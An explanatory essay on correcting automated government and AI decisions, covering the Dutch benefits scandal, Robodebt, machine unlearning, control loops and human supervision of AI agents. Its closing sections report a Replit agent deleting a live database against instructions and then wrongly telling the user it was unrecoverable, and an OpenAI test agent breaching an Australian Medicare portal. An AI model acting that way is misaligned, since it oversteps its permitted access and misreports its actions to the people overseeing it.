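A parent could suffer all five without ever having had a high risk score. The parliamentary committee that investigated the scandal therefore blamed the legislature and the courts as well as the tax administration in *Ongekend onrecht* (2020). Nobody has published a reliable count of the victims whom the model selected. The case shows less about machine learning than about the harm done when a flawed process selects people and no one softens the harsh rule then applied to them.

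By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied for compensation and the Dutch state had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026). Each recognised parent receives at least €30,000, and the average award was €40,418. These awards totalled just over €1.7 billion, according to official answers to Parliament reproduced on berthub.eu.

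The whole operation costs far more, with a budget of €11.3 billion over several years, according to answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house of the Dutch parliament. That is about €258,000 for each recognised parent, though the money also covers debts, support from municipalities, separate schemes for children and former partners, and staff. A tenth of this budget could have paid for checking a great many cases before the agency stopped the benefits.

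Repair has taken so long because the tax administration had no stored set of better decisions to fall back on. The finance ministry's caseworkers had to search old systems year by year and ask each parent to tell their story. A quick first check missed about 14,740 parents whom the full assessment later identified as victims, a third of the final total. The assessments were almost complete by the end of 2025, but the ministry had dealt with only 11,200 of the 19,903 objections to its repair decisions. It agreed at least partly with 37% of the objections it ruled on.

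The flat minimum of €30,000 was an attempt to speed up compensation, and it resembles England's choice to use the higher grade. It gave most victims a substantial sum before anyone had calculated their loss, but it also made mistakes more expensive. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation wrongly. The minister rejected this, writing that the records NRC relied on can show that the tax administration sent a standard letter, but not whether or how a parent answered it. She also refused to reassess people, because the state had promised that nobody recognised as a victim would have to pay the money back. Too little evidence survives to confirm or refute NRC's figure.

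More than 20,000 parents have claimed compensation for damage beyond the standard award, and the ministry expects about 26,000. The original route for these claims, a committee that examined each loss, would have taken another ten to twenty years, so the government has steered parents towards faster routes and aims to compensate everyone by the end of 2027. Most of them choose a foundation called SGH, whose process starts with a personal conversation. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that SGH was completing about 300 claims a month in September 2026 and needed to complete at least 675. In July it had about 7,250 claims in hand, which would take two years at 300 a month. Nieuws.nl's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* reports that the government is expected to miss its target.

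Courts have tried to speed this up by making the state pay a penalty for each day it is late. In June 2026 the Council of State concluded that these penalties no longer worked as an incentive. When tens of thousands of complicated claims are waiting, paying the penalties may be easier than finding people who can decide the claims.

### What the reversals could not return

Money is the easiest thing to return, because one euro is as good as another and banks keep records. But a late repayment may not buy what the original money would have bought. Suppose a family had to sell their house for €200,000 in 2013 and is repaid €200,000 in 2026, when the house costs €400,000. The repayment covers only half the price. The Dutch rules recognise losses from the forced sale of a home, but the family still won't get the same house back if someone else lives in it, or the years their children would have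 spent at the nearby school.

Compensation schemes have to invent a price for lost **time**. The Dutch scheme pays €500 for each half-year of trouble, from the first bad news until the decision in the full assessment, so a parent whose trouble lasted twelve years gets €12,000. It also adds 25% of the amount the parent wrongly lost, so someone who lost €20,000 gets a further €5,000. These sums let caseworkers treat people alike without asking them to prove their distress, but nobody thinks a parent would have accepted €1,000 for a year of such trouble, and the price is too low to make the state act faster.

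Compensation can pay for medical treatment, as the Dutch scheme does, but it can't undo an illness. The cause of the illness is also often unclear. Parents who think the standard amounts are too low can ask for an individual calculation, but they then have to show plausibly that the benefits affair caused the damage and how large the damage was. That would be reasonable in an ordinary lawsuit, but these parents need to explain a breakdown or a lost job from ten years ago. The doctor may have retired and the employer closed since then, so delays in compensation make the necessary evidence harder to get.

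Lost opportunities are harder still to value because nobody can observe them. An English student who missed a course in 2020 could sometimes take it a year later, since the university knew which offer she had lost. A Dutch mother who did not open a shop in 2014, because she owed the tax office €30,000, has no comparable record of her loss. The shop might have failed within a year or employed ten people by now. Nobody can know which, so an individual assessment can't establish what she lost, and a standard payment gives her something without measuring it.

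The loss of family life is the clearest example of a harm that an official can reverse on paper but not in fact. Since 2005, Dutch courts have placed more than 3,500 children of affected parents outside their homes, and only an estimated 5% have returned, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire*. The number of placements caused by the scandal is contested. Statistics Netherlands compared affected families with similar ones in 2022 and did not find that the scandal had made child-protection measures more likely. But a comparison of averages can't rule out that debt broke up particular families. 1848.nl's *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (2026), a government letter, describes these young people as having suffered one state intervention on top of another, beginning with the wrongful demands for money.

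Gerda and Jurgen Deceuninck lost their two daughters to a foster family while they tried to sort out their finances. After many legal proceedings they regained parental authority, but the girls did not come home at once because they had built a life with the foster family, where the younger had lived since she was three months old. The girls were also victims of the placement, and moving them back quickly could have harmed them a second time. In the housing example, by contrast, correcting Ana's case meant disrupting the lives of other people who had relied on the mistake. Both girls now live at home again, one after 10 years and 9 months and the other after 11 years and 9 months, time their father said you can never get back.

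The state could still give such families an account of what happened, even after the children have grown up. Parents and children had asked a state commission to reopen the individual files and find out why each placement happened. EenVandaag reports that the commission will, for now, give only a general judgement.

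## Does overriding one decision change the next ones?

The official who restarts Ruth's claim in the fourth week is too late for two payments, but in good time for every claimant the program hasn't wrongly stopped yet. If her case leads the agency to fix its rule, a late override gives people some control over what the program does next. This takes four steps:

1. **The agency records the reversal**, so that somebody besides the official knows about it.
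2. **Somebody identifies the reason.** "Claimant sent bank statements" is true but no use to a programmer. "Two names against one number" points to the faulty rule.
3. **The agency changes the rule or the model.**
4. **It reopens similar past cases**, for example by searching for other stopped claims where the names differ.

Agencies can stop at any of these steps. Michigan's unemployment agency reached the third in 2015, when it brought back human review of new fraud findings but left the old findings in force.

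### Complaints as fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways the U.S. Congress supervises federal agencies. In *police-patrol* oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative and looks for violations. In *fire-alarm* oversight, Congress sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups challenge an agency's decisions, and it steps in when they complain. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress mostly used fire-alarm oversight, whereas many scholars had thought it neglected its duty to supervise agencies because it did so little systematic inspection.

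They argued that fire alarms usually serve Congress better. With patrols, Congress spends much of its time on decisions that nobody minds, and misses violations outside the sample. With fire alarms, the people who complain do much of the work of finding problems. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) explains that the prospect of an alarm may also deter agencies from misbehaving. Pettit's idea of citizens as editors relies on a similar effect.

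The theory looks even better for software, because a program repeats its mistakes. Suppose a faulty rule wrongly stops 1,000 claims, and each claimant has only a 0.5% chance of appealing. About five people will appeal, so appeals will repair almost none of the loss. But the chance that at least one person appeals is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%, and one appeal can be enough to draw attention to the faulty rule.

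This helps only if somebody responds. If the officials who handle appeals trace and report the fault one time in 100, the chance that anyone learns of it falls to about 5%. Hall and Miler (2008) similarly argue that Congress's procedures for controlling agencies sometimes work only if individual legislators decide to intervene.

Other objections concern the people who complain. Cameron and Gordon cite the economist Canice Prendergast's point that clients complain when an office refuses them a benefit but not when it wrongly grants one. An agency that learned only from complaints would never hear about the ineligible families in HMRC's Child Benefit check, so it needs patrols to find them. Complainants can also raise so many false alarms that the overseer stops listening, and an alarm is easy to dismiss if nobody can easily verify it. Ruth's bank statements are easy to verify, but a suspicion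 that a model disadvantages older applicants is not, because no single applicant has the evidence.

Seifter (2018) found that American state agencies are generally less transparent than federal ones, and that watchdog groups and journalists follow them less closely. *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector*, which uses the Los Angeles police as its example, argues that outside monitoring can also make officials worry too much about being investigated.

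### Robodebt's unheeded alarms

Appeals should have easily exposed the flaw in Australia's Robodebt scheme, because its fixed rule kept making the same error and an independent tribunal kept noticing it. From July 2015 to November 2019, the government averaged welfare recipients' income from tax records, much as Michigan's program did, and compared the result with the fortnightly earnings they had reported. It issued debts to those who couldn't explain a difference.

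Robodebt unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). Under the previous process, a compliance officer reviewed the files with the largest discrepancies and often asked the employer for details, whereas Robodebt left recipients to disprove the scheme's figure.

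People with Robodebt debts could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, later counted the tribunal's decisions. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, reports that between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal's first tier questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 decisions and accepted averaging in about 114. The tribunal therefore questioned the method in almost four out of five of these cases, but the department kept using it.

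The clearest warning came in March 2017 from Terry Carney, a tribunal member. He asked the department specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. It didn't attend, and its written reply left two of his questions unanswered. Carney ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a debt in law. The department concluded that it had no grounds to challenge his ruling, but it didn't mention the ruling to the tribunal in later cases, even though its duties as a government litigant required it to.

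The department could have asked the tribunal's second tier to settle the dispute over averaging, but it never did. The tribunal usually published second-tier decisions, whereas first-tier hearings were private and their decisions unpublished, so one claimant's win didn't help the next. In May 2018 an internal recommendation advised against one such challenge because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The department justified continuing to use the method on the grounds that not every tribunal member had rejected it.

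Losing individual cases also cost the department little. The average unlawful claim was about A$4,100, so cancelling all 431 debts would have cost about A$1.8 million, or a thousandth of the total, if they were of average size. Conceding that averaging was unlawful would have meant giving up the whole scheme.

The rulings reached few people in the department who could have changed the rule. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that there was "no system or policy in place" for reviewing tribunal decisions. Nobody told the department's top official about the adverse rulings. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews, admitted she had never read the 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

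Poor record-keeping can't be the whole explanation, though. In December 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers had advised that averaging was inconsistent with the law. The commission's preface, reproduced in APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), describes officials going to great lengths to please ministers who wanted savings, as well as "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the missing legal basis. It also says that the ombudsman, the information commissioner and the tribunal had not hindered the scheme. Fire-alarm oversight assumes that whoever is alerted to a problem wants to fix it, but the tribunal's warnings went to the department that was counting on the savings.

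### What finally ended the scheme

The scheme ended after people challenged it in the Federal Court, where a government loss would be public. In November 2019 the government conceded that it had not validly raised a debt against Deanna Amato, whose tax refund it had seized. A class action on behalf of everyone affected began the same month. IPAA Queensland's *Unpacking the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023) credits the threat of that action and the court's ruling with making the government close the scheme, refund what it had collected and write off the remaining debts. The judgments date the end of the scheme to November 2019, while Kyrou dates its final termination to June 2020.

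In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement of about A$112 million on top of the refunds. It also declared that a debt was invalid if it rested solely on averaged tax data, with no evidence that the person had earned a steady income. The declaration covered every class member, whether or not they had appealed. But the settlement offered no payment to almost a third of them (Williams, McEwan and Carter, 2021, *Robodebt class action settlement proves monetary compensation not an essential ingredient*).

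The judge in 2021 saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission then uncovered more evidence, and the claimants' lawyers appealed against their own settlement. In June 2026 the court set that settlement aside and let the claimants add a claim for *misfeasance in public office*, which covers knowing or reckless abuse of official power. It approved another A$475 million in compensation, including A$35 million for the company that funded the litigation. The government separately pays A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration.

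About 125,000 people have registered for a share of the settlement, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), which works out at an average of roughly A$3,500 each. The administrator expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and, from mid-2028, to start paying people who chose an individual assessment, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Anyone who didn't register gets nothing from this round. The number registered is less than a third of the number of people from whom the scheme unlawfully claimed money, so low take-up limits compensation for a whole class much as it limits appeals.

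### Remedies that act on the whole system

The refunds are still a documented success. The court cases ended the rule, which years of individual appeals had left in place, and returned money to hundreds of thousands of people, most of whom had never gone to a tribunal. Other remedies can also act on a whole system at once.

| Remedy | Who starts it | Does it reach people who never complained? | Main weakness |
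|---|---|---|---|
| Class action | Affected people and their lawyers | Yes, though they may have to register for payment | Takes years and needs funding |
| Court order to stop | One claimant may be enough | For future decisions; past ones may need a further order | The agency can concede the case before a ruling |
| Regulator's suspension | A regulator | For future decisions; past ones may need a further order | Needs a regulator with the power and will to act |
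| Audit of reversal patterns | The agency, a tribunal or an ombudsman | Only if the agency searches its old cases | Finds only faults that people contest, and may bind nobody |

A serious problem with relying on court orders is that an operator can concede a case early, giving the claimant everything they asked for while leaving the rule in place. In *Arguing with AI*, Diakopoulos (2026) lists strategic concessions among the ways operators of AI systems respond to challenges, along with denial, delay and withholding information. He favours collective challenges because groups have more resources and can keep up the pressure for longer. It is also harder to end a group's challenge by settling with one member at a time.

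Australia has tried to make its tribunal better at alerting the government to problems. The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024. Its president must tell ministers and agencies about systemic problems and publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law. The tribunal can compel an agency to attend a hearing. A senior panel can issue guidance decisions, which most other members must take into account in similar cases. The government also revived the Administrative Review Council, an oversight body that it had defunded in 2015.

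Kyrou would like to think that these powers would have led the tribunal to act against Robodebt by March 2017. He acknowledges that the department could still have settled a test case to avoid a ruling, but thinks the tribunal's president could have alerted ministers and the council. This is plausible, but he was president of the old tribunal when he said it, so he was hardly a neutral judge of its successor. The Administrative Review Council's *Social security inquiry Issues Paper* shows that the social services department still usually does not attend first-tier hearings, and that the law restricts access to the senior panel in social security cases.

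The department still does not treat every tribunal ruling as final. In August 2024 a tribunal decision cast doubt on how the department recalculated another group of debts, and that October the department announced that it would proceed on its own interpretation of the law. The method was different from Robodebt's, and the department may have been right. But an agency that thinks a tribunal is wrong should ask a court to decide, which the department failed to do under Robodebt.

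Auditing reversals for patterns is the cheapest of the four remedies and possibly the fastest. The Commonwealth Ombudsman wants agencies to send senior executives quarterly figures on how often the tribunal overturns agency decisions, including trends in settled cases. Only two of the four agencies it examined had an agency-wide plan for learning from tribunal cases. The Global Privacy Assembly also recommends looking for patterns in the AI decisions that reviewers overturn, and warns that human oversight can't make up for a fundamentally flawed system.

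### When appeals become training data

When a system follows fixed rules, a programmer who knows why a decision was reversed can usually change the relevant line of code. A machine-learning model has no such line because it learns from past cases, each with a *label* such as "eligible" or "ineligible". The obvious way to teach it about a mistake is to correct the label and train it again. But if the agency corrects only the labels of people who win appeals, the new training data will reflect who appeals.

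Suppose the agency wrongly refuses 500 of the 2,000 eligible applicants in each of two groups. In group A, 20% of those wrongly refused win an appeal, and in group B 5% do.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 500 | 500 |
| Labels corrected after appeals | 100 | 25 |
| Wrong labels left | 400 | 475 |
| Eligible people labelled "eligible" before corrections | 75% | 75% |
| The same, after corrections | 80% | 76.25% |

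The agency made the same number of mistakes in both groups, and every correction was right. Yet the corrected data makes group A, whose members appeal more often, look more deserving than group B. A model trained on that data may refuse fewer people in group A next year. This can happen even if the data doesn't record anyone's group, as long as it includes something that differs between the groups, such as postcode. A manager who tracked only the number of appeals the agency lost would see an improvement.

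The agency could adjust for this by counting each corrected case in group A five times and each one in group B 20 times, which gives 500 for each group. To do so, it would need to know how many wrong refusals there were in each group, which it can't learn from appeals alone. It would have to check a random sample of the uncontested refusals. Even then, the adjustment works only if the people who won appeals resemble those who never appealed. The agency could avoid that assumption by correcting the wrong labels it finds in the random sample, provided the check is good enough to find them.

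### Can a model unlearn a mistake?

Correcting a label doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. During training, a program makes many small adjustments to the model's internal numbers, and each adjustment depends on the ones before it. The finished model doesn't store Ruth's case in one place where an engineer could delete it. Adding £360 to her account works in any order, but the order of training steps generally affects the result, so nobody can simply subtract one afterwards.

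*Machine unlearning* is the attempt to remove the influence of particular examples from a trained model. The reliable method is to retrain the model from scratch without them. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, reduced the retraining needed by splitting the data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. With ten equal parts, removing one example means retraining only one of the ten models, though each model sees less data and may be less accurate.

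For large models, even this can be too expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to adjust the finished model directly. The results so far are discouraging. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2025) tested several such methods on image classifiers and language models trained partly on deliberately corrupted data. The methods failed to remove the effects of that data, even with a fairly large amount of computation. Wrong refusals are also bad examples whose effects an agency would want to remove, although they aren't sabotage.

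Knowledge that a model appears to have forgotten can also return. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that after unlearning with methods designed to preserve general abilities, language models still retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have forgotten. Storing the models' numbers less precisely, a routine way to save memory, raised this to 83%.

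A model that scores benefit claims on a few dozen facts is usually small enough to retrain from scratch, so an agency may not need any of these methods. Its bigger problem is finding the bad examples. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) found in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* that most methods, including retraining without the examples known to be bad, work well only if somebody has identified most of the bad data. In group B, appeals identified 25 of the 500 bad examples.

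A regulator can also order a company to delete the model. In December 2023 the U.S. Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. The settlement banned the chain from using such technology for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them. Deletion removes everything the model learned from its mistakes, including the mistakes nobody had found. A shop may not need to do anything more, but a benefits agency would still have to decide next month's claims and reopen the ones its old model had refused.

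## What is left to override when a system acts continuously?

Ruth's program makes at most one decision about her per payment. Other systems act thousands of times a day by running a *control loop*, in which they measure something, compute a response, act on it and measure again. A thermostat, for example, reads the room temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off and takes another reading. Each action changes the next measurement, so the loop corrects many of its own mistakes within minutes.

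Herrmann uses parking a car to show how fast a loop can run. A driver who parks by hand judges and corrects the car's movement every 0.1 to 0.5 seconds. With automatic parking, the driver picks the space, presses start and leaves those corrections to the software. She can still stop the car while small children walk past, take the wheel for a moment, or make the car turn earlier to keep it off the soil around a tree. These interventions are all temporary and have to happen while the car is moving.

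### A complaint about traffic lights

In an invented example, software retimes the lights at a junction every 90 seconds. Sensors count the cars on a main road and a side street, and the software divides the next 90 seconds between the two roads to minimize drivers' total waiting time. Changing the lights takes ten of those seconds. Pedestrians cross the main road while the side street has a green light, but the software doesn't count them.

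Leila walks with a frame and needs 20 seconds to cross, but the side street's green light lasts only ten. An official decides her complaint 30 days later. By then the signal has run 28,800 cycles, and no official can lengthen the green lights in any of them.

To see what the official can still do, suppose that 20 cars arrive on the main road and five on the side street in each cycle. They arrive evenly and clear the junction as soon as their light turns green. If the side street gets *g* seconds of green, it has a red light for 90 − *g* seconds and the main road has one for *g* + 10. A car that meets a red light waits for half of it on average, so the total waiting time per cycle, in seconds, is

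**W = [20(g + 10)² + 5(90 − g)²] / 180**

This is lowest at *g* = 10, where drivers wait a combined 222 seconds. The software is doing what the city asked. The official can change the next setting, the limits on the software's choices, or the objective.

| Change | Green for the side street | Can Leila cross? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 seconds | No |
| An operator lengthens the next cycle | 20 seconds, once | Once |
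| A minimum of 20 seconds | 20 seconds | Yes |
| The objective counts pedestrians' waits too, with five pedestrians per cycle | 23 seconds | Yes |
| The same objective, with Leila alone | 13 seconds | No |

The minimum raises the drivers' total wait to 236 seconds, or about half a second more per car. A limit like this can protect even one person. Changing the objective helps Leila only when enough other people are crossing with her, because an objective that adds everybody's waiting together protects people roughly in proportion to their numbers.

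Past cycles are still useful as evidence. Herrmann describes a plant operator who wants a maintenance system to raise fewer false alarms about a pump. Before relying on a higher alarm threshold, she can check old cases to see whether it would still have caught the real failures. The traffic office could likewise replay the past month with a 20-second minimum, if it has kept the sensor counts. The replay would be approximate, because longer queues in one cycle would have changed the next. It should also include the neighbouring junctions, since a queue that grows here may block the junction behind it.

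### Who gets to change the objective?

Santoro says Los Angeles and New York already use AI to adjust traffic signals. He argues that audits and reviews come too late for such systems, because the important choices were made when the city told the system what to optimise. He distinguishes administrative errors, such as poor calibration, from political ones, such as failing to settle how much efficiency to give up for fairness. Leila can reasonably report a broken sensor to a complaints desk. But her objection to a ten-second green light is political, and the person who answers complaints probably can't decide it.

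Santoro wants the city to set limits before it switches a system on, including what the system may optimise, which data it may use, and when it must pass a matter to a human or shut down. This is close to the agenda that Baum and colleagues want people to write for AI agents. Santoro names no case in which residents got a city to change what its signals optimise, so we can't tell from his argument how long Leila would have to wait.

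Officials have changed such settings themselves. In March 2020, as coronavirus restrictions began, the transport authority in New South Wales made pedestrian signals in central Sydney come on automatically so that people didn't have to touch the buttons. In 2021 Transport for London reversed the default at 18 crossings, so pedestrians have a green light until a vehicle approaches. The Sydney change suggests that the technical work can be quick once someone with authority wants it, so most of Leila's 30 days would presumably be spent deciding whether to act. However, neither change started with an individual's complaint.

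### Turning the thermostat back down

Decisions about home electricity use are easier to override because the person can often act while they are still in effect. Some American electricity companies pay customers for permission to raise their thermostat settings for a few hours on hot afternoons, which reduces the demand for air conditioning. A customer who gets too hot can normally turn the setting back down. This doesn't undo the discomfort already felt, but it prevents more without requiring an appeal or an official.

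Customers can opt out of an event only if they know it is happening. In June 2021 the Houston television station KHOU reported on a family who woke from a nap in an overheated house because a company had raised their thermostat to 78°F (26°C). They had unknowingly joined the programme through an offer that came with the thermostat. They could have opted out at any time, and did so once they found out. A low opt-out rate is therefore ambiguous in the same way as a low override rate, because people may have been comfortable, out or asleep.

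The company can also take the override away. On 30 August 2022, Xcel Energy locked about 22,000 Colorado customers out of their thermostats for several hours during what it called an energy emergency, according to the TV station Denver7. Some said their homes reached 88°F (31°C). The customers had joined the program voluntarily, for a $100 credit and $25 a year, but they had usually been able to opt out of an event.

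Xcel has a clear reason to limit opt-outs. Suppose the programme saves one kilowatt in each of 22,000 homes, or 22 megawatts in total. If a tenth of the customers opt out on a mild afternoon, the company loses 2.2 megawatts of that saving. If six in ten opt out on the hottest day of the year, it loses about 13 megawatts. Customers most want the override when using it most harms everybody else. That may justify a lock in a real emergency, but customers should know about it before they accept the $100, and anyone with a medical need for cooling should be exempt.

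### How often do people step in when agents act?

An AI agent also works in a loop: it takes a step, reads the result and chooses the next step. The steps have no fixed timing, and a harmless one may be followed by one that sends a message nobody can take back. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives detailed figures on how people supervise such systems. It covers Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, and a sample of 998,481 individual actions by agents that customers built on its models.

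Claude Code asks for approval before each action unless the user switches this off. People who had used it fewer than 50 times switched approval off completely in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (stretches of uninterrupted work), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. They moved from approving each action (being in the loop) to monitoring the agent and interrupting it (being on the loop).

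Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign that experienced users are watching. That's plausible, but these users may just be giving the agent harder tasks that need more help. Only about a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. In other cases, for example, the agent was slow or the user already had enough to continue alone. Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask questions, and on the most complex tasks it did this more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic says it can't tell whether Claude Code stopped at the right moments.

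The time a person has to intervene varies widely. Half of all turns ended within about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes by early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier. A person who interrupts one of these long turns at minute 40 does so after most of the work is done.

In the larger sample, 73% of actions appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. These are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded a human in the loop when there was none.

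Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but a task can involve many actions. If a task takes 50 actions and the irreversible ones fall at random, the chance that it includes at least one is 1 − 0.992⁵⁰, or about 33%. They probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so many tasks will contain none and some will contain several. Nearly half of the sample came from software engineering, where programmers routinely keep old versions of their files, so the irreversible share may rise as agents take on more work in sales or finance. Anthropic also looked at each action separately and couldn't see how the actions combined, as when an agent makes 200 small edits that are each easy to undo but together leave a document that nobody can untangle.

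Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require human approval of every action. It has an interest in that conclusion because it sells agents, but the research on tired and deferential reviewers also supports it. A sensible compromise would be to require approval only for the 0.8% of actions that are irreversible. But the agent would have to recognise those actions in advance, and Anthropic calculated its figure by classifying actions after they had happened.

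### Undo and damage limits

Researchers have tried to make more of an agent's actions reversible. In *GoEX* (2024), Shishir Patil and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose letting an agent act first and having a person check the result. They argue that people often find it easier to judge an outcome than the command that produces it. For example, someone who can't read database code can still see that half the customer records are missing.

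This works only if the person can do something about a bad result, so GoEX has two protections. The first is *undo*. For files, the system keeps earlier versions. For a database, it can hold a change open until the user accepts it, or run a second command that reverses the first, which is the compensating transaction described earlier. If the agent has posted a message in a workplace chat, the system can delete it. When an action can't be reversed, GoEX relies on *damage confinement*, which limits what the agent can do. For example, the user might let it read email but not send any.

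Undo has gaps. A colleague may read a chat message before the agent deletes it. For some services, GoEX has a language model write the reverse command, so the user depends on a model both to take the action and to undo it.

Commercial products now offer partial undo. Since September 2025, Claude Code has saved a checkpoint before each edit it makes, which the user can restore. The checkpoints don't cover changes the agent makes by running commands, such as deleting files. Researchers have also built undo into agents that repair faults in cloud computing services. One such system, *STRATUS* (2025), reverses any repair that leaves the service worse than before and then tries another. On two sets of test problems, it fixed at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents. Computing services suit this approach because engineers can restore a stored configuration exactly.

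The user also has to know that undo is available. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, although he had told it not to change anything. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data. He restored it anyway, but if he had believed the agent, the deletion would have been permanent.

Physical actions are harder to undo. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, point out that a blocked message leaves nothing to undo, whereas a robot may have dropped an object or hit someone before it is stopped. They put a separate layer of software between the agent and the robot. This layer checks each action against written rules, monitors it as it happens, and can interrupt it, attempt a recovery or hand control to a person.

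In 1,000 randomised trials, this layer blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed mid-task, unsafe actions continued 22.2% of the time, compared with 100% without the layer, and 90.7% of recoveries succeeded. The layer detected only 61.3% of violations during execution. Rival systems that checked actions beforehand did it equally well, so the gain came from monitoring and recovery.

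All of this happened in a simulation, where collisions do no real damage. "Recovery" means bringing the robot back to a safe state, which doesn't repair anything it broke, so the 90.7% doesn't measure how much harm a person could reverse in a real kitchen or warehouse.

### Files on an Australian Medicare portal

An undo function can't help once an agent has read something it shouldn't have. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and opened non-public files as well as public ones. OpenAI was testing an internal model without the usual safeguards and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament.

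| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
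| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The public learns of it | 97 |

(Some accounts give 18 June for the access, which is probably the American date.)

By the time anyone in Australia could respond, almost three months had passed since the access. Officials could close the portal, fix the weakness and look for signs of further access. The government also plans to move the data to a newer platform, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. These measures protect the files from future intrusions but can't undo the earlier access. Even if OpenAI deleted whatever the agent had copied, Australia would largely have to take the company's word that no copy remained.

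The harm appears to have been small. OpenAI said the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that its review had found no evidence of access to patient records. Services Australia rated the impact as low and checked OpenAI's account against its own logs. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still called the situation "obviously unacceptable" and wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed it. The same 88 days would have passed if the files had held patients' diagnoses, and the remedies would have been no better.

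ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap between August and September to "validating and investigating the facts". That explanation looks weak here, although the wish to check first is understandable. Services Australia needed only five days from the email to confirm the weakness and close the portal, so an email on 12 August could have ended the exposure about four weeks sooner. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, accepted this at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying that it is "better to inform, even with partial information".

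The Australian government relied on OpenAI to tell it about the breach. Kwon agreed that it "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI found the breach only by reviewing billions of test and training runs after its agents had attacked the technology company Hugging Face in July. By October the review covered about 50 petabytes of data and cost more than US$500,000 a day, and OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations worldwide.

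Monitoring the agents as they work should be faster. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests and that an alarm goes off if they misuse the internet. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this let the company alert the New South Wales government to another case within 48 hours. That is much faster than 83 days, but an agent can still read many files in 48 hours. An alarm that stops the agent would limit the exposure directly, while a notice only lets the recipient begin to respond.

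### Government services that act without an application

Abu Dhabi promotes a feature of its government app, TAMM, that acts before residents ask. The feature, AutoGov, renews certain licences and arranges medical appointments, according to *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026) from the state news agency, WAM. It also settles payments. One user quoted in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi’s AI service Tamm to be made available to international governments* (2026) was waiting for a reminder to renew his licence when he got a notification that "it was done".

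Most people would welcome that. The government claims that AutoGov saves residents 17 million dirhams (about US$4.6 million) a year in late fees and fines (WAM, *Hazza bin Zayed visits TAMM Factory*, 2026). The figure is the operator's own, but people often forget to renew licences, and a system that prevents this helps them. Unlike Ruth's agency, which took something away before she could object, AutoGov mostly gives people what they would have asked for.

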